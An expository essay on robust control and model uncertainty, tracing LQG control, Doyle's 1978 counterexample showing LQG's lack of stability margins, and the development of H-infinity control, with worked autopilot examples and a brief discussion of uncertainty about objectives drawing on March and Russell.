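# Robust control and model uncertainty: why engineers and economists doubted their models before their goals

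## Two things a decision-maker can be unsure of

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs decisions that still work when the mathematical model behind them is wrong. Engineers developed it from the mid-1970s, mostly under the name H-infinity control, after the mathematical measure of amplification it uses. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent later brought the approach to macroeconomics, where the system under control is an economy and the decision-maker may be a central bank or a household. In both fields, the decision-maker is unsure how the world will respond to an action. The designer normally treats the goal, such as a steady flight or low inflation, as known. But people can also be wrong about their goals, and those mistakes cause a different kind of damage.

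### Action, model, objective

A decision problem needs a set of available actions, a model that maps each action to an outcome, an objective that scores the outcomes, and a rule for choosing. Control engineers call the system that responds to the action the "plant". They usually write the objective as a cost and minimize it, while economists maximize a utility and AI researchers maximize a reward. Managing Research Library's *rational choice*, a reference entry based on the organization theorist James March, gives the same parts as four questions: what actions are possible, what might follow from each, how valuable those consequences are to the decision-maker, and how to choose among the actions. A decision-maker can be unsure how the plant responds, which is model uncertainty, or which objective is right, which is objective uncertainty.

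Suppose an autopilot's only job is to hold altitude. It works by feedback, repeatedly measuring the altitude error and applying a correction in proportion. The amount of correction for a given error is called the gain, which American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* explains with the example of a car holding its speed. The aircraft is now 100 metres too low. According to the designer's model, each degree of nose-up command regains 10 metres by the next altimeter reading. If the designer sets a high gain of one degree for every 10 metres of error, the autopilot commands ten degrees, and in the model this single command returns the aircraft to exactly the right altitude.

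If the model is wrong and the real aircraft climbs 25 metres per degree, the first command lifts it 250 metres and leaves it 150 metres too high. The next leaves it 225 metres too low, and every later correction increases the error by half. A gentler gain, one degree for every 20 metres of error, would have worked on the same aircraft. Its first command overshoots by 25 metres, and its second leaves an error of about 6 metres.

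In the opposite case, the model is right and the objective is wrong. The ten-degree command works as predicted and the altitude error drops to zero. But the designer's objective counted only altitude error, and the people on board also cared how violently the aircraft got there. The textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* covers this case. A cost that penalizes position error alone may yield a controller that moves faster than the designer wants, and the designer then has to add a penalty on velocity. The car in American Scientist's article arguably has the same problem. If it cannot hold 60 on the way uphill, a controller that corrects for accumulated error may make up the shortfall by going 80 down the other side and get the driver a speeding ticket.

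If the model is wrong, the next altimeter reading will differ from the prediction. But every reading can match the prediction even when the objective is wrong, and then only someone who knows what the flight was for can detect the error.

### Feedback and the quadratic cost

Feedback is already a response to model uncertainty. Athans (1972), an MIT control theorist, illustrates this in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, a tutorial written partly for economists. He imagines a designer who computes the ideal sequence of inputs from the model and applies it to the real plant, with no random disturbances and perfect measurement. The plant generally still won't follow the ideal path, because the model leaves out second-order effects, its parameter values are nominal, the starting point may be slightly off, and small early deviations can grow. The designer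 therefore needs feedback even without noise.

How hard the feedback should push is a matter for the objective, and the standard choice is the linear-quadratic cost ("linear" describes the plant, "quadratic" the cost):

J = Σ ( q × error² + r × effort² )

The sum runs over time. The weight q sets how heavily error counts, and the weight r sets how heavily control effort counts, such as elevator deflection in an aircraft or changes in government spending in an economy. With many variables, the two weights become matrices, Q and R. Only their relative size matters, since multiplying both by the same positive constant doesn't change which control is best.

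If the autopilot looks one correction ahead, with q set to 1 and r to 100, doing nothing leaves a 100-metre error and a penalty of 10,000. The full ten-degree command removes the error but also has a penalty of 10,000, all of it for effort. A five-degree command, which corresponds to the gentle gain, has the minimum penalty of 5,000, with 2,500 for the remaining 50 metres and 2,500 for effort. A larger q makes the controller faster and a larger r makes it slower. Athans offers the same rule of thumb for the general case.

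Given a linear plant and these weights, a computer can find the best gains by a known procedure. LQG control extends this method to include Gaussian noise (random disturbances with a bell-curve distribution) and a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state from imperfect measurements. Engineers later found that LQG control could be fragile when the model was slightly wrong.

Choosing the weights is less systematic. The textbook concedes that minimizing such a cost is "rarely the true design objective". The true objective is often hard to express mathematically, and even when it can be written down, solving for the best controller is usually next to impossible. The textbook recommends trying a dozen or more combinations of Q and R in software, which takes a few hours, and keeping the gains whose response is closest to what the designer wants. Athans describes a similar practice based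 on experience and trial simulations, and reports no universal agreement on how to do it.

The choice of weights matters a good deal. One of the textbook's examples is a building with a single heater and two temperatures, roughly downstairs and upstairs, which the heater cannot control independently. A designer might weight downstairs by day and upstairs by night. With the same building, the same model and the effort weight at 0.01, moving all the weight from downstairs to upstairs cuts the gain on the downstairs temperature from about 99 to 11 and raises the upstairs gain from about 1 to 66.

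In Athans's account, the quadratic cost that engineers call the objective also serves to keep the linear model accurate. A linear model of a nonlinear plant omits terms that grow with the square of the deviation from the planned path. Penalizing squared deviations keeps the plant in the region where the model is accurate, and the designer can choose Q and R as a bound on the omitted terms. The operator's goals enter earlier, through a separate cost that determines the planned path and may not be quadratic.

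### Noise, model doubt, and two ways to choose

Gusts push the aircraft up and down. If the designer knows their distribution, she can calculate each command's expected cost, which is its average cost over the possible gusts, weighted by their probability, and choose the command with the lowest. Gusts whose pushes average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, add 400 to the expected cost of every command, so the best command is still five degrees.

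This is a simple example of what control theorists call certainty equivalence. Athans and Chow (1972), in *Introduction to Stochastic Control Theory and Economic Systems*, set out the conditions for it: a linear model with known parameters, Gaussian disturbances that add to the outcome, and a quadratic objective. The decision-maker can then replace the unknown quantities with their expected values and proceed as if certain. If the parameters themselves are random, this shortcut no longer gives the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing an action from what one observes. Suppose each degree regains either 5 or 15 metres, with equal odds. The average is still 10, but the best command falls from 5 degrees to about 4.4, because a larger command makes the outcome more uncertain.

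The equal odds had no basis. The economist Frank Knight kept the word "risk" for chances that one can measure and called the rest uncertainty. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg described a proposal for inferring numerical probabilities from a person's choices, provided the choices satisfy certain constraints. Much or perhaps all of Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty would then become risk, and doubt about a model would call for averaging, just as gusts do. Ellsberg went on to dispute the proposal.

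A designer who will not name probabilities can use worst-case choice instead, which picks the action whose worst outcome, over a stated set of possibilities, is best. This rule can disagree sharply with averaging. Suppose the true response in the two-gain example is either 10 or 25 metres per degree, and each gain is scored by how many metres off the aircraft is after two corrections. The sharp gain leaves an error of 0 metres if the response is 10, as modelled, and 225 if it is 25. The gentle gain leaves 25 and about 6 metres in the same two cases. If the designer gives the 25-metre response a 5% chance, the expected error is about 11 metres for the sharp gain and 24 for the gentle one, so averaging favours the sharp gain. Worst-case choice favours the gentle gain because its largest error is 25 metres, compared with 225 for the sharp gain.

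Averaging depends on the 5% probability, and the preferred option changes when that probability rises to a little over 10%. Worst-case choice needs no probability, but somebody has to decide which responses belong in the set, and it adds 25 metres of error on every flight where the model was right.

### Two guesses, one of them neglected?

Both rules can apply to objectives as well as models. A designer could list several candidate objectives and average over them, or guard against the worst. March (1978) wrote in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* that rational choice involves two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and one about uncertain future preferences. Some twenty years of behavioural studies had helped to organize revisions of the first guess into a body of theory called bounded rationality, which concerns how people with limited knowledge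 and computing power actually choose. Work on the second guess was still just beginning.

March opens the 1988 reprint of the essay with a student who asked him whether decision theory might make people's decisions worse. He replied that the case for it rested on clients' willingness to pay for it and on theorems, which hold if the situation is "correctly specified" and the procedures are correctly applied. A wrong objective violates the first condition, just as a wrong model does.

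March's second guess, about what people will want later, is a little narrower than uncertainty about the objective, which also includes the possibility that the autopilot's designer has misdescribed what the crew wants today. His history covers theories of human choice, so it cannot by itself show that engineers also overlooked uncertainty about objectives.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the broader charge in *If We Succeed* (2022). AI, he writes, has always worked within a "standard model" in which people specify a fixed, known objective and the machine optimizes it. He finds the same pattern in other fields: control theorists minimize cost functions, operations researchers maximize rewards, statisticians minimize expected loss, and economists maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. In the 1980s, he writes, AI researchers accepted uncertainty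 about the current state of the world and the effects of actions, but still assumed that the objective was perfectly known. He calls uncertainty about objectives "surprisingly understudied" and proposes machines that learn the objective from people.

Russell's list fairly describes how these fields write down their problems, but he doesn't survey what their members worried about. The workshop that Athans and Chow were introducing provides a little evidence on that. In May 1972 about 40 economists and 20 control theorists met at Princeton. Robert Pindyck presented optimal policies for a model of the US economy with a quadratic penalty on missed targets, no random disturbances and known parameters. Gregory Chow included random disturbances. H. Woods Bowman and Anne Marie Laporte let the parameters be random as well, and Edward Prescott studied a policy-maker who steers the economy while still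 learning how strongly it responds. The uncertainty grows from paper to paper, and all of it concerns the model. In Athans and Chow's account, no paper has a policy-maker who is unsure which welfare function is right.

The participants did recognize that goals were open to doubt, though. Chow ran his calculations under several welfare functions. Charles Holt argued for specifying such functions even without agreement on them, because the ad hoc rules then in use might not be optimal under any reasonable one. Athans and Chow recommended studying how policies perform under various assumptions about both the welfare function and the model's parameters. Like the engineer with a dozen trial pairs of Q and R, an economist following this advice holds the objective fixed within each calculation and questions it between calculations.

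Engineers and economists may have had a good reason to doubt their models before their goals. If the weight on effort is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the expected cost of any command is the same as with a weight of 100, so the designer can use a single fixed objective. Uncertainty about the aircraft's response did not average out this way. Russell grants that uncertainty over objectives can be averaged out when nothing will ever resolve it, but this no longer works once further evidence about the true objective can arrive.

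Engineers and economists did doubt their goals, and some of them said so in print. But they seem not to have developed a theory of that doubt to match their theory of uncertainty about the system being controlled, with explicit sets of possible objectives and guarantees that hold across each set. If so, the reason could be that a designer who dislikes the result can change the weights in the objective and run the program again, or that a wrong objective, unlike a wrong model, doesn't show up in instrument readings.

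## How optimal controllers proved fragile

In LQG control, a Kalman filter estimates the plant's state, and a feedback gain turns that estimate into a command. The state is the list of numbers, such as an aircraft's altitude and climb rate, from which the model can predict what happens next. Theorists had proved that this combination gives the best average performance, by the designer's chosen measure, if the model is right. In the mid-1970s engineers at MIT and Honeywell began to find out how the controller behaved when the model was wrong. In some cases an error of a few per cent made it unstable.

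### The estimate and the gain

Suppose the altitude autopilot starts exactly 100 metres low and commands five degrees. Its model predicts an error of 50 metres at the next reading, but the altimeter shows 80. Some of the 30-metre gap comes from a gust and some from the altimeter. If both have a standard deviation of 20 metres, the Kalman filter moves its estimate halfway from the prediction to the reading, to 65 metres low. In general, that fraction is the variance of the prediction divided by the combined variance of prediction and reading, so a noisier altimeter keeps the estimate closer to the model's prediction. The gentle gain of one degree per 20 metres then gives a command of 3.25 degrees, and the cycle repeats.

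With several state variables, the same two steps become

x̂′ = A x̂ + B u + k (y − C x̂)

u = −g x̂

Here x̂ is the estimate, x̂′ its rate of change, u the command and y the measurement. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B how commands affect it, and C which parts of it the instruments measure. The filter runs a copy of the model and corrects the estimate in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted measurements.

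Designers can compute the two gains separately. The control gain g depends only on A, B and the cost weights, and the filter gain k only on A, C and the noise levels. This works because, if the model is right, a command moves the plant and the copy by the same amount and so doesn't affect the difference between them, which is the estimation error. The expected cost therefore splits into a part due to estimation error, which no command can change, and a part that the controller can minimize by treating the estimate as the true state. Control theorists call this the separation principle. *LQG Robustness* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, presents the guaranteed stability of the resulting loop as "the great news" about an LQG design.

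The cancellation fails if the plant and the copy respond differently to commands. If the plant responds m times as strongly, the estimation error gains an extra term, (m − 1)Bu. Each command then disturbs the estimate used to compute the next one, creating a feedback loop that the design calculations omit.

### Early warnings and two bad results

Athans (1971), in *The role and use of the stochastic linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem in control system design*, presented LQG as a general approach to controlling an uncertain nonlinear plant. He also saw where it was weak, remarking the same year that "the most pressing need" seemed to concern modelling inaccuracy (quoted in Safonov and Fan's *Editorial* (1997), a short history of what followed).

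Rosenbrock and McMorran, two Manchester engineers, were harsher in *Good, bad, or optimal?* (1971). They argued that quadratic optimal control of an industrial plant near a steady state was usually not feasible, and could have serious defects where it was. Safonov and Fan quote their "essential requirement" that changes of loop gains "in all combinations" should leave an adequate stability margin. A stability margin is how far the plant's gain or phase can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The autopilot with the sharp gain stays stable until the aircraft responds twice as strongly as modelled, and the one with the gentle gain until it responds four times as strongly. The LQG calculation does not require an adequate margin. Classical engineers had worked with margins for decades, but by 1975, according to Safonov and Fan, most doctoral students in control no longer studied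 the classical methods.

Theorists encountered the problem when they tried LQG on realistic plants. Systems Control Inc. had carried out a classified design study for the Trident submarine, with Athans as a consultant. Safonov and Fan write that in simulations with moderately rough seas, the LQG controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980), written closer to the time, gives a more technical account of a study for the submarine's automatic depth-keeping. One of two actuators saturated (reached its limit and stopped responding to larger commands), and the loop became unstable. The two accounts fit together if rough water drove the actuator to its limit, though neither states this. Both seem to come from Athans, and they are hard for anyone else to check because the study was classified.

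The other disappointment involved the F-8C Crusader, a fighter that NASA was using to test digital flight control. *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft Using the Multiple Model Adaptive Control (MMAC) Method*, by Athans, Greene and colleagues, described the design in December 1975. The MIT team had linear models for 16 flight conditions and built a complete LQG controller, with its own Kalman filters, for each. They set the cost weights by deciding which deviations justified the most violent response. A normal acceleration of 6 g, for example, justified moving the elevator at its maximum rate. For the wind, they assumed that the aircraft was flying through cumulus clouds. An adaptive scheme then used the filters' prediction errors to estimate which model fitted the current flight.

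Safonov and Fan quote the 1977 journal version's conclusion that the study had pinpointed "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need for "common sense pragmatic techniques to modify the design based on 'pure' theory". They consider this wording a euphemism and count the F-8C, like the Trident, as a case of neglected stability margins. The evidence is thinner for the F-8C. The quoted sentence doesn't name the weaknesses, and the team was trying out a new adaptive scheme as well as LQG, so either may have caused the trouble.

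### What full measurement guarantees

Athans had been a leading advocate of LQG and was eager to repair it. His student P. K. Wong completed a master's thesis on the problem in 1975. In a paper drawn from it, Wong and Athans (1975) wrote that researchers had neglected the robustness of LQG designs, although experience showed that they worked very well when the models were fairly accurate. The first results were reassuring. They concerned the linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator, which is LQG without the filter and assumes exact measurements of every state variable.

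For a plant with a single command, the reassurance comes from an inequality that Rudolf Kalman published in 1964. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase Margin*, credit it as the source of these regulators' robustness. Let the complex number L(ω) record how a sine wave of frequency ω changes in size and phase on one trip round the loop, leaving out the sign reversal that makes the feedback negative. If L equals −1, the sign reversal returns the wave exactly as it started. The oscillation can then sustain itself, and the loop is at the edge of instability. Kalman showed that an LQ regulator satisfies

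|1 + L(ω)| ≥ 1

at every frequency, which keeps L at least one unit away from −1.

The guarantees follow from geometry. If the plant responds a times as strongly as the model, L becomes aL, and the loop reaches the edge of instability when aL = −1, or L = −1/a. The inequality keeps L out of the stretch of the real axis between −2 and 0, so this can only happen if a is a half or less. The loop therefore stays stable if the plant's response is stronger than the model's by any amount, or weaker by less than half. A phase change rotates L without altering its size, so it can bring L to −1 only if L already has size 1. The closest such point to −1 that the inequality allows forms an equilateral triangle with −1 and 0, so L would have to turn through at least 60 degrees to reach −1.

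Wong extended the gain result to plants with several commands, even when all the gains change together. In *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, Safonov and Athans (1977) added the 60-degree phase margin in every channel. Lehtomaki and colleagues later stressed that these guarantees require the matrix of effort weights, R, to be diagonal, meaning the cost contains no products of different commands. They constructed an LQ regulator with a non-diagonal R and an arbitrarily small gain margin.

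Even with a diagonal R, the guarantee would not have covered the Trident's saturated actuator, because saturation can reduce an actuator's effective gain by much more than half. Kalman's inequality also requires the loop's response at high frequencies to fall in inverse proportion to frequency. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that a physical system's response falls at least as fast as the inverse square of frequency. No real loop can therefore satisfy the inequality at every frequency.

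### A counterexample with two states

A sensor for every state variable is often impossible or too expensive, so the practical question was how much of the LQ guarantee survives with a Kalman filter in the loop. In 1978 John Doyle of Honeywell answered that none of it does. His counterexample is a plant with two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

With semicolons separating matrix rows, A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1 0]. Without control, both variables grow exponentially. The disturbance w has intensity σ and acts equally on both variables. The instruments measure only x₁, with noise v of intensity 1. The cost accumulates at the rate q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so Q = q[1 1; 1 1] and R = 1.

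The standard equations give a control gain of f[1 1], with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and a filter gain of d[1; 1], with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If q and σ are both 1, then f and d are both 2 + √5, or about 4.24.

Suppose first that the controller measures both variables exactly. The command is −f(x₁ + x₂), and if the real plant responds m times as strongly as the model, the loop is stable when mf > 2. The response can therefore rise without limit or fall to 47% of its modelled value without destabilizing the loop. The loop also tolerates about 62 degrees of extra phase lag, slightly more than Kalman's inequality guarantees.

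Now restore the filter, with its model still set to m = 1. The loop has four variables, two states and two estimates, and a fourth-degree polynomial governs its motion. The loop can be stable only if every coefficient of that polynomial is positive. Two of them depend on m:

linear coefficient: d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

constant: 1 + (1 − m)df

The product df is about 17.9, so the constant turns negative when m exceeds 1 + 1/17.9, or 1.056. The linear coefficient turns negative when m falls below 0.875. Positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient, and the full test, the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, puts the lower limit at about 0.921. With the filter in place, the optimal controller therefore tolerates a plant response only about 8% weaker or 5.6% stronger than modeled, and it tolerates only 9 degrees of extra phase lag.

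Larger values of q and σ shrink the margin further. If both are 100, then f and d are about 12.2 and a rise of 0.7% destabilizes the loop. The limit approaches zero as q and σ grow. Doyle noted the irony that control folklore recommended making a loop less sensitive by assuming a larger disturbance or by lowering the penalty on effort, which has the same effect as raising q. Even with small values, the tolerated rise is always below one sixteenth, or 6.25%, because f and d approach 4 as q and σ approach zero.

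Lehtomaki and colleagues call the counterexample extreme, but they add a published single-input design with a phase margin of less than 10 degrees. Such designs can look quite reasonable in a plot of their response against time. Lehtomaki and colleagues also cite work in which LQG controllers have better margins than full state feedback, so designers have to test each case. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) later dismissed even the LQ guarantees as "of no practical value" and called the notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly".

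### Where the blame fell

If m really is 1, no other controller has a lower expected cost than Doyle's. The theorists' methods guaranteed stable and even optimal controllers if the plant model was accurate enough, and Safonov and Fan thought the mistake was simply to suppose that it was. Isaac Horowitz, whose 1963 textbook few people in the field were reading by then, had understood that the accuracy of the model largely determines what feedback can achieve. Engineers could have blamed the stated cost instead of the model, since Rosenbrock and McMorran had complained that the optimal design ignored something essential.

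The counterexample gives some technical support for blaming the model. No value of q raises the tolerated increase to 6.25%, so changing that weight in the cost function cannot solve the problem. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that updating the filter's model whenever the plant changes restores the LQ margins in full, even if both gains stay the same. To do this, however, the designer would have to know how the plant had changed.

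Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. In his example, if the designer pretends that the disturbance has an intensity of a million and enters only where the command does, in the equation for x₂, the filter relies much less on its copy of the plant to predict what a command will do. With the control gain unchanged, the loop then stays stable when the plant's response is anywhere from about half to six times its modelled value. As the pretended intensity grows, the margins approach those of full state feedback, provided the plant is minimum phase, which roughly means that it does not start by moving the wrong way. In *Optimal Linear Control* (1979), Honeywell's final report to the Office of Naval Research, Harvey, Safonov and colleagues also warned that controllers with state estimators have no guaranteed margins and offered a method for adjusting the estimator.

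After this repair, the filter is no longer the best estimator for the noise the designer actually expects, so the controller no longer minimizes the stated cost function if the model is right. The designer accepts this loss and includes a disturbance that nobody believes is real to represent doubt about the plant.

### Errors in several loops at once

Aircraft specifications did include margins. The US military rules that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote required designers of multiple-loop systems to vary the gain and phase of one feedback path while holding all the others at their nominal values. But a change of speed or altitude alters the effectiveness of every control surface at once. Rosenbrock and McMorran had pointed to this danger with their phrase "in all combinations".

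Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example of a system with two control loops. It stays stable if the gain in either loop alone rises by any amount or falls to zero. The second command also pushes the first variable, 50 times as strongly as the first command does. But if just over 8% of the first command leaks into the second with its sign reversed, the system becomes unstable, which testing one loop at a time would not reveal.

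In 1978 Gunter Stein assembled a group of consultants at Honeywell in Minneapolis that included Doyle, Safonov and Nils Sandell. After discussions with Alan Laub of MIT, they adopted the singular value, a tool from numerical computing. A feedback system with several loops reaches the edge of instability when the matrix I + L, the counterpart of 1 + L for a single loop, has no inverse at some frequency. The smallest singular value of that matrix is the size of the smallest change, of any kind and in any combination of loops, that would leave it without an inverse. In the two-loop example, its lowest value across all frequencies guarantees stability for a leak of up to about 7%, close to the 8% that actually destabilizes the system.

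The group presented the approach at the Allerton Conference that October, and the following April more than 30 researchers met at MIT for a workshop on robustness. Lehtomaki and colleagues warned that the new measure could be too conservative, because the small change that would destabilize a loop in theory may never occur in the physical system. They thought the fundamental problem was describing which errors a given model is likely to have, and that engineers could probably solve it only through experience with real applications.

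## How H-infinity control represents an uncertain plant

Doyle's repair for LQG added a fictitious disturbance to the model of the plant, whereas H-infinity control represents uncertainty about the plant directly. The designer keeps the model, now called the nominal plant, and adds an estimate of how wrong it could be at each frequency. Together these define a set of plants, and the controller has to work for all of them. In their textbook *Feedback Control Theory*, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) treat this as the basic technique of the subject. They note that although the need for it seems obvious, researchers found a tractable way to meet it only in the early 1980s.

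### A disk at every frequency

At each frequency, a complex number P records how the nominal plant changes the size and phase of a sine wave, just as L did for one trip round the loop. The textbook concentrates on the set of plants

P(1 + W D)

Here W is the largest relative error the designer thinks possible, and it can vary with frequency. D is any stable system whose gain is at most 1 at every frequency. If W is 0.2 at some frequency, the real response there can lie anywhere in a disk centred on the modelled response, with a radius equal to 20% of the modelled response's magnitude. The real plant may respond up to 20% more strongly or weakly than the model, or its phase may differ by up to about 12 degrees. The designer assumes nothing else about D, which represents whatever she doesn't know about the plant.

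W usually grows with frequency. Suppose the model leaves out a delay of up to a tenth of a second. At one cycle every six seconds, the full delay changes the response by only 10%. At five cycles a second, it makes the response half a cycle late, so the real plant moves up when the model predicts it will move down, an error of 200%. Doyle and colleagues cover every delay up to a tenth of a second with a single W, which is about 22% at the lower frequency and 200% at the higher one.

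Doyle and Stein, both then at Honeywell, describe the same pattern in physical systems generally. The model omits resonances, delays and diffusion, which leave the phase completely unknown at high frequencies. As frequency rises, the error eventually exceeds the model's whole response.

### The small-gain test

Two quantities derived from L, now calculated for the nominal plant, govern most of what follows:

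S = 1 / (1 + L)

T = L / (1 + L)

The sensitivity S is the fraction of an output disturbance that remains after the feedback acts. The complementary sensitivity T is the fraction of a command, and of sensor noise, that reaches the output. With a loop gain of 4, S is 0.2 and T is 0.8, so a slow gust that would have pushed the aircraft 100 metres off course leaves it 20 metres off. The designer wants both S and T to be small, but they always add up to 1. Doyle and colleagues call this trade-off the main issue in design.

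T also determines how much a modelling error matters. A signal leaving the unknown system D travels round the rest of the loop and returns to D multiplied by −WT. D then multiplies the signal's size by at most 1. If |WT| is below 1 at every frequency, the signal shrinks on each trip, and the contributions from all the trips add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.

This applies the small-gain theorem, under which a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their peak gains is less than 1. George Zames, later at McGill University, and Irwin Sandberg of Bell Labs developed such conditions for nonlinear systems in the mid-1960s. Zames suggested in 1966 that coarse information about a system, without its internal details, might be enough to draw useful conclusions about its behaviour. According to Safonov and Fan, control theorists in 1975 still regarded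 the theorem as an exotic plaything for specialists in nonlinear systems.

For the disk-shaped set, a line of algebra shows that the test is exact:

1 + (1 + W D)L = (1 + L)(1 + W T D)

The real loop is at the edge of instability when the left side is zero. The first factor on the right is never zero, because the designer has made the nominal loop stable. The second factor cannot be zero if |WT| stays below 1. But if |WT| reaches 1 at any frequency, the set contains a plant whose D has the phase that makes WTD equal to −1, and that plant destabilizes the loop. The controller therefore stabilizes every plant in the set if and only if the peak of |WT| is below 1, assuming that the real plant has as many unstable modes as the model. In Doyle's LQG counterexample, where a 5.6% stronger response caused instability, |T| is about 18 at its lowest frequency.

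The H-infinity norm of a stable system is its peak gain over all frequencies. The H comes from the mathematician Hardy, who introduced the relevant family of function spaces. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, calls the name "somewhat unfortunate".

### Why Zames gave up the quadratic norm

LQG measures a system by its quadratic norm, which in effect averages the squared gain over frequencies. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, proposed using the peak gain instead. He had presented an earlier version of the paper at the Allerton Conference in 1979.

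One of Zames's reasons was that a designer can't average properly without knowing how the disturbance's power is spread over frequencies. In audio design, he pointed out, the disturbance is often one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and the designer doesn't know which. An amplifier with a low average gain can still respond badly to a particular tone.

The second limitation, which he considered more serious for feedback, is that two systems with small quadratic norms can have a large norm when connected in series. Suppose that the frequency range consists of 100 equal bands, and that each system has a gain of 10 in the same single band and 0 in the others. The average squared gain of each system is 1, so each has a quadratic norm of 1. In series, they have a gain of 100 in that band, an average squared gain of 100 and a quadratic norm of 10. This can't happen with the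 peak gain, because the peak of a product never exceeds the product of the peaks. Feedback with an uncertain plant involves many such products, because the unknown error passes through the controller and the plant each time it goes around the loop. A designer who knows the quadratic norm of the error therefore can't easily tell how large its effects will be.

Minimizing the peak gain means protecting against the worst frequency. This approach, the field's best-known commitment to the worst case, began largely because it made the algebra convenient. Zames wrote that, compared with probabilistic methods, minimax methods "do not necessarily represent uncertainty with greater fidelity" and that his concern was the ability to handle products of systems. He added that a ball of possible plants could be a cruder description than a probability distribution but was usually easier to work with in feedback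 problems.

The peak of S alone is useless as a target because no controller can bring it below 1. Every physical plant's response fades as frequency rises, so L approaches 0 and S approaches 1. Zames therefore introduced a weight. In current notation, the designer minimizes the peak of |Wp S|. The performance weight Wp is large at the low frequencies where disturbances matter and small at high frequencies.

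This let him state precisely how uncertainty about the plant reduces feedback's ability to lower sensitivity. If the designer knows the plant exactly, and it is minimum phase, feedback can make the weighted sensitivity as small as one likes. Zames and Francis (1983), in *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*, extended the theory to unstable plants and gave explicit formulas for systems with one input and one output.

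### A game against the disturbance

The H-infinity norm also measures how much a system can amplify a signal's energy. *Theory of Robust Control*, a set of lecture notes by Scherer, defines that energy as the square root of the signal's integrated square. By this measure, the largest amplification possible for any input equals the system's peak gain. A controller that keeps the norm low therefore limits the effect of every disturbance of finite energy, including the most harmful one.

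Kwakernaak compares this to a game in which the designer seeks the best protection against the worst disturbance that nature has in store. The usual score of the game is

Σ ( error² + r × effort² − γ² × disturbance² )

An imagined opponent picks the disturbance to make the score large, and the designer picks the controller to make it small. Each unit of squared disturbance lowers the score by γ². If the plant starts at rest and the opponent can never make the score positive, no disturbance's energy is amplified by more than a factor of γ².

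The altitude autopilot gives a one-move version of this game. The aircraft is 100 metres low, each degree of command regains 10 metres, and with r at 100 the best command was five degrees. The opponent now adds a gust after seeing the command. If the command leaves an error of x metres, the opponent's best gust adds another x/(γ² − 1). At γ² = 2 the gust doubles the remaining error, and the best command rises to about 6.7 degrees. As the penalty γ² grows, the gust shrinks towards zero and the best command returns towards five degrees. If γ² falls below 1, the opponent always gains more from a larger gust than it loses to the penalty, and no command can limit the damage.

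Robust control can therefore require a larger command. Guarding against a worst-case gust raises the best command here, whereas averaging over the possibilities when the aircraft's response to commands was uncertain lowered it from 5 to about 4.4 degrees.

In a real design problem, the game goes on indefinitely and the controller sees only noisy measurements. A procedure developed by 1984 solved this problem in principle, but it required heavy computation and produced large, complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) replaced it with a method close to the one LQG designers already used. An LQG designer solves two matrix equations, called Riccati equations, one for the control gain and one for the filter gain. The 1989 method also uses two, but each has an additional term for the opponent, with the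 opposite sign, so a suitable solution doesn't always exist.

The designer picks a value of γ. A controller with a norm below γ exists if and only if both equations have stabilizing solutions, both solutions are positive definite, and the largest eigenvalue of their product is below γ². The last condition connects estimation with control, which LQG treats separately. If the conditions hold, the designer lowers γ and repeats the test until they fail. The controller needs no more state variables than the plant and its weights together. As γ grows, the controller approaches the LQG controller.

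These results made H-infinity design possible with ordinary software, and several packages were under development when the paper appeared. Safonov and Fan trace the game back to work by Medanic in 1967 and to a theory that Mageirou and Ho published in 1977, which other researchers independently rediscovered ten years later.

### Performance on every plant in the set

Stability is easy to guarantee if nothing else matters. As Kwakernaak notes, a controller that does nothing makes T zero, so if the plant is stable and stays stable under every error considered, the loop has the best possible score for robustness. It also does nothing about gusts. The useful requirement is that the loop should reduce errors by a stated amount, on every plant in the set. For the set P(1 + W D), this holds if and only if

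|Wp S| + |W T| < 1

at every frequency. Take a frequency at which L is 4, so that S is 0.2 and T is 0.8. The designer wants the feedback to at least halve errors, which means that S must be at most 0.5 and Wp is 2. If the plant model could be off by 50%, W is 0.5, and the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The design passes. If the model could be off by 80%, the sum is 0.4 + 0.64 = 1.04, and it fails.

In the worst case, an 80% model error leaves the plant with a fifth of its modelled response. The loop gain drops from 4 to 0.8 and S rises to 1/1.8, or about 0.56, so feedback no longer halves the control error. With a 50% model error, the loop gain drops to 2 and S rises only to a third. Feedback still halves the control error for model errors up to 75%, where the loop gain is 1 and S is exactly a half.

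At 80%, the design meets each requirement separately. The nominal performance figure is 0.4 and the stability figure is 0.64, both well below 1. A designer who checked only the model's performance and the real plant's stability would miss the problem.

The designer could fix it by raising the loop gain. At a gain of 9, S is 0.1 and T is 0.9, and the sum falls to 0.92. But this works only if the model's error is below 100%. As the gain increases, T approaches 1 and |WT| approaches W, so at a frequency where W exceeds 1, a high gain destabilizes some plant in the set. Because S and T add to 1, no controller can pass at a frequency where both Wp and W are above 1. The designer therefore has to give up on reducing disturbances at frequencies where she doesn't know even the sign of the plant's response.

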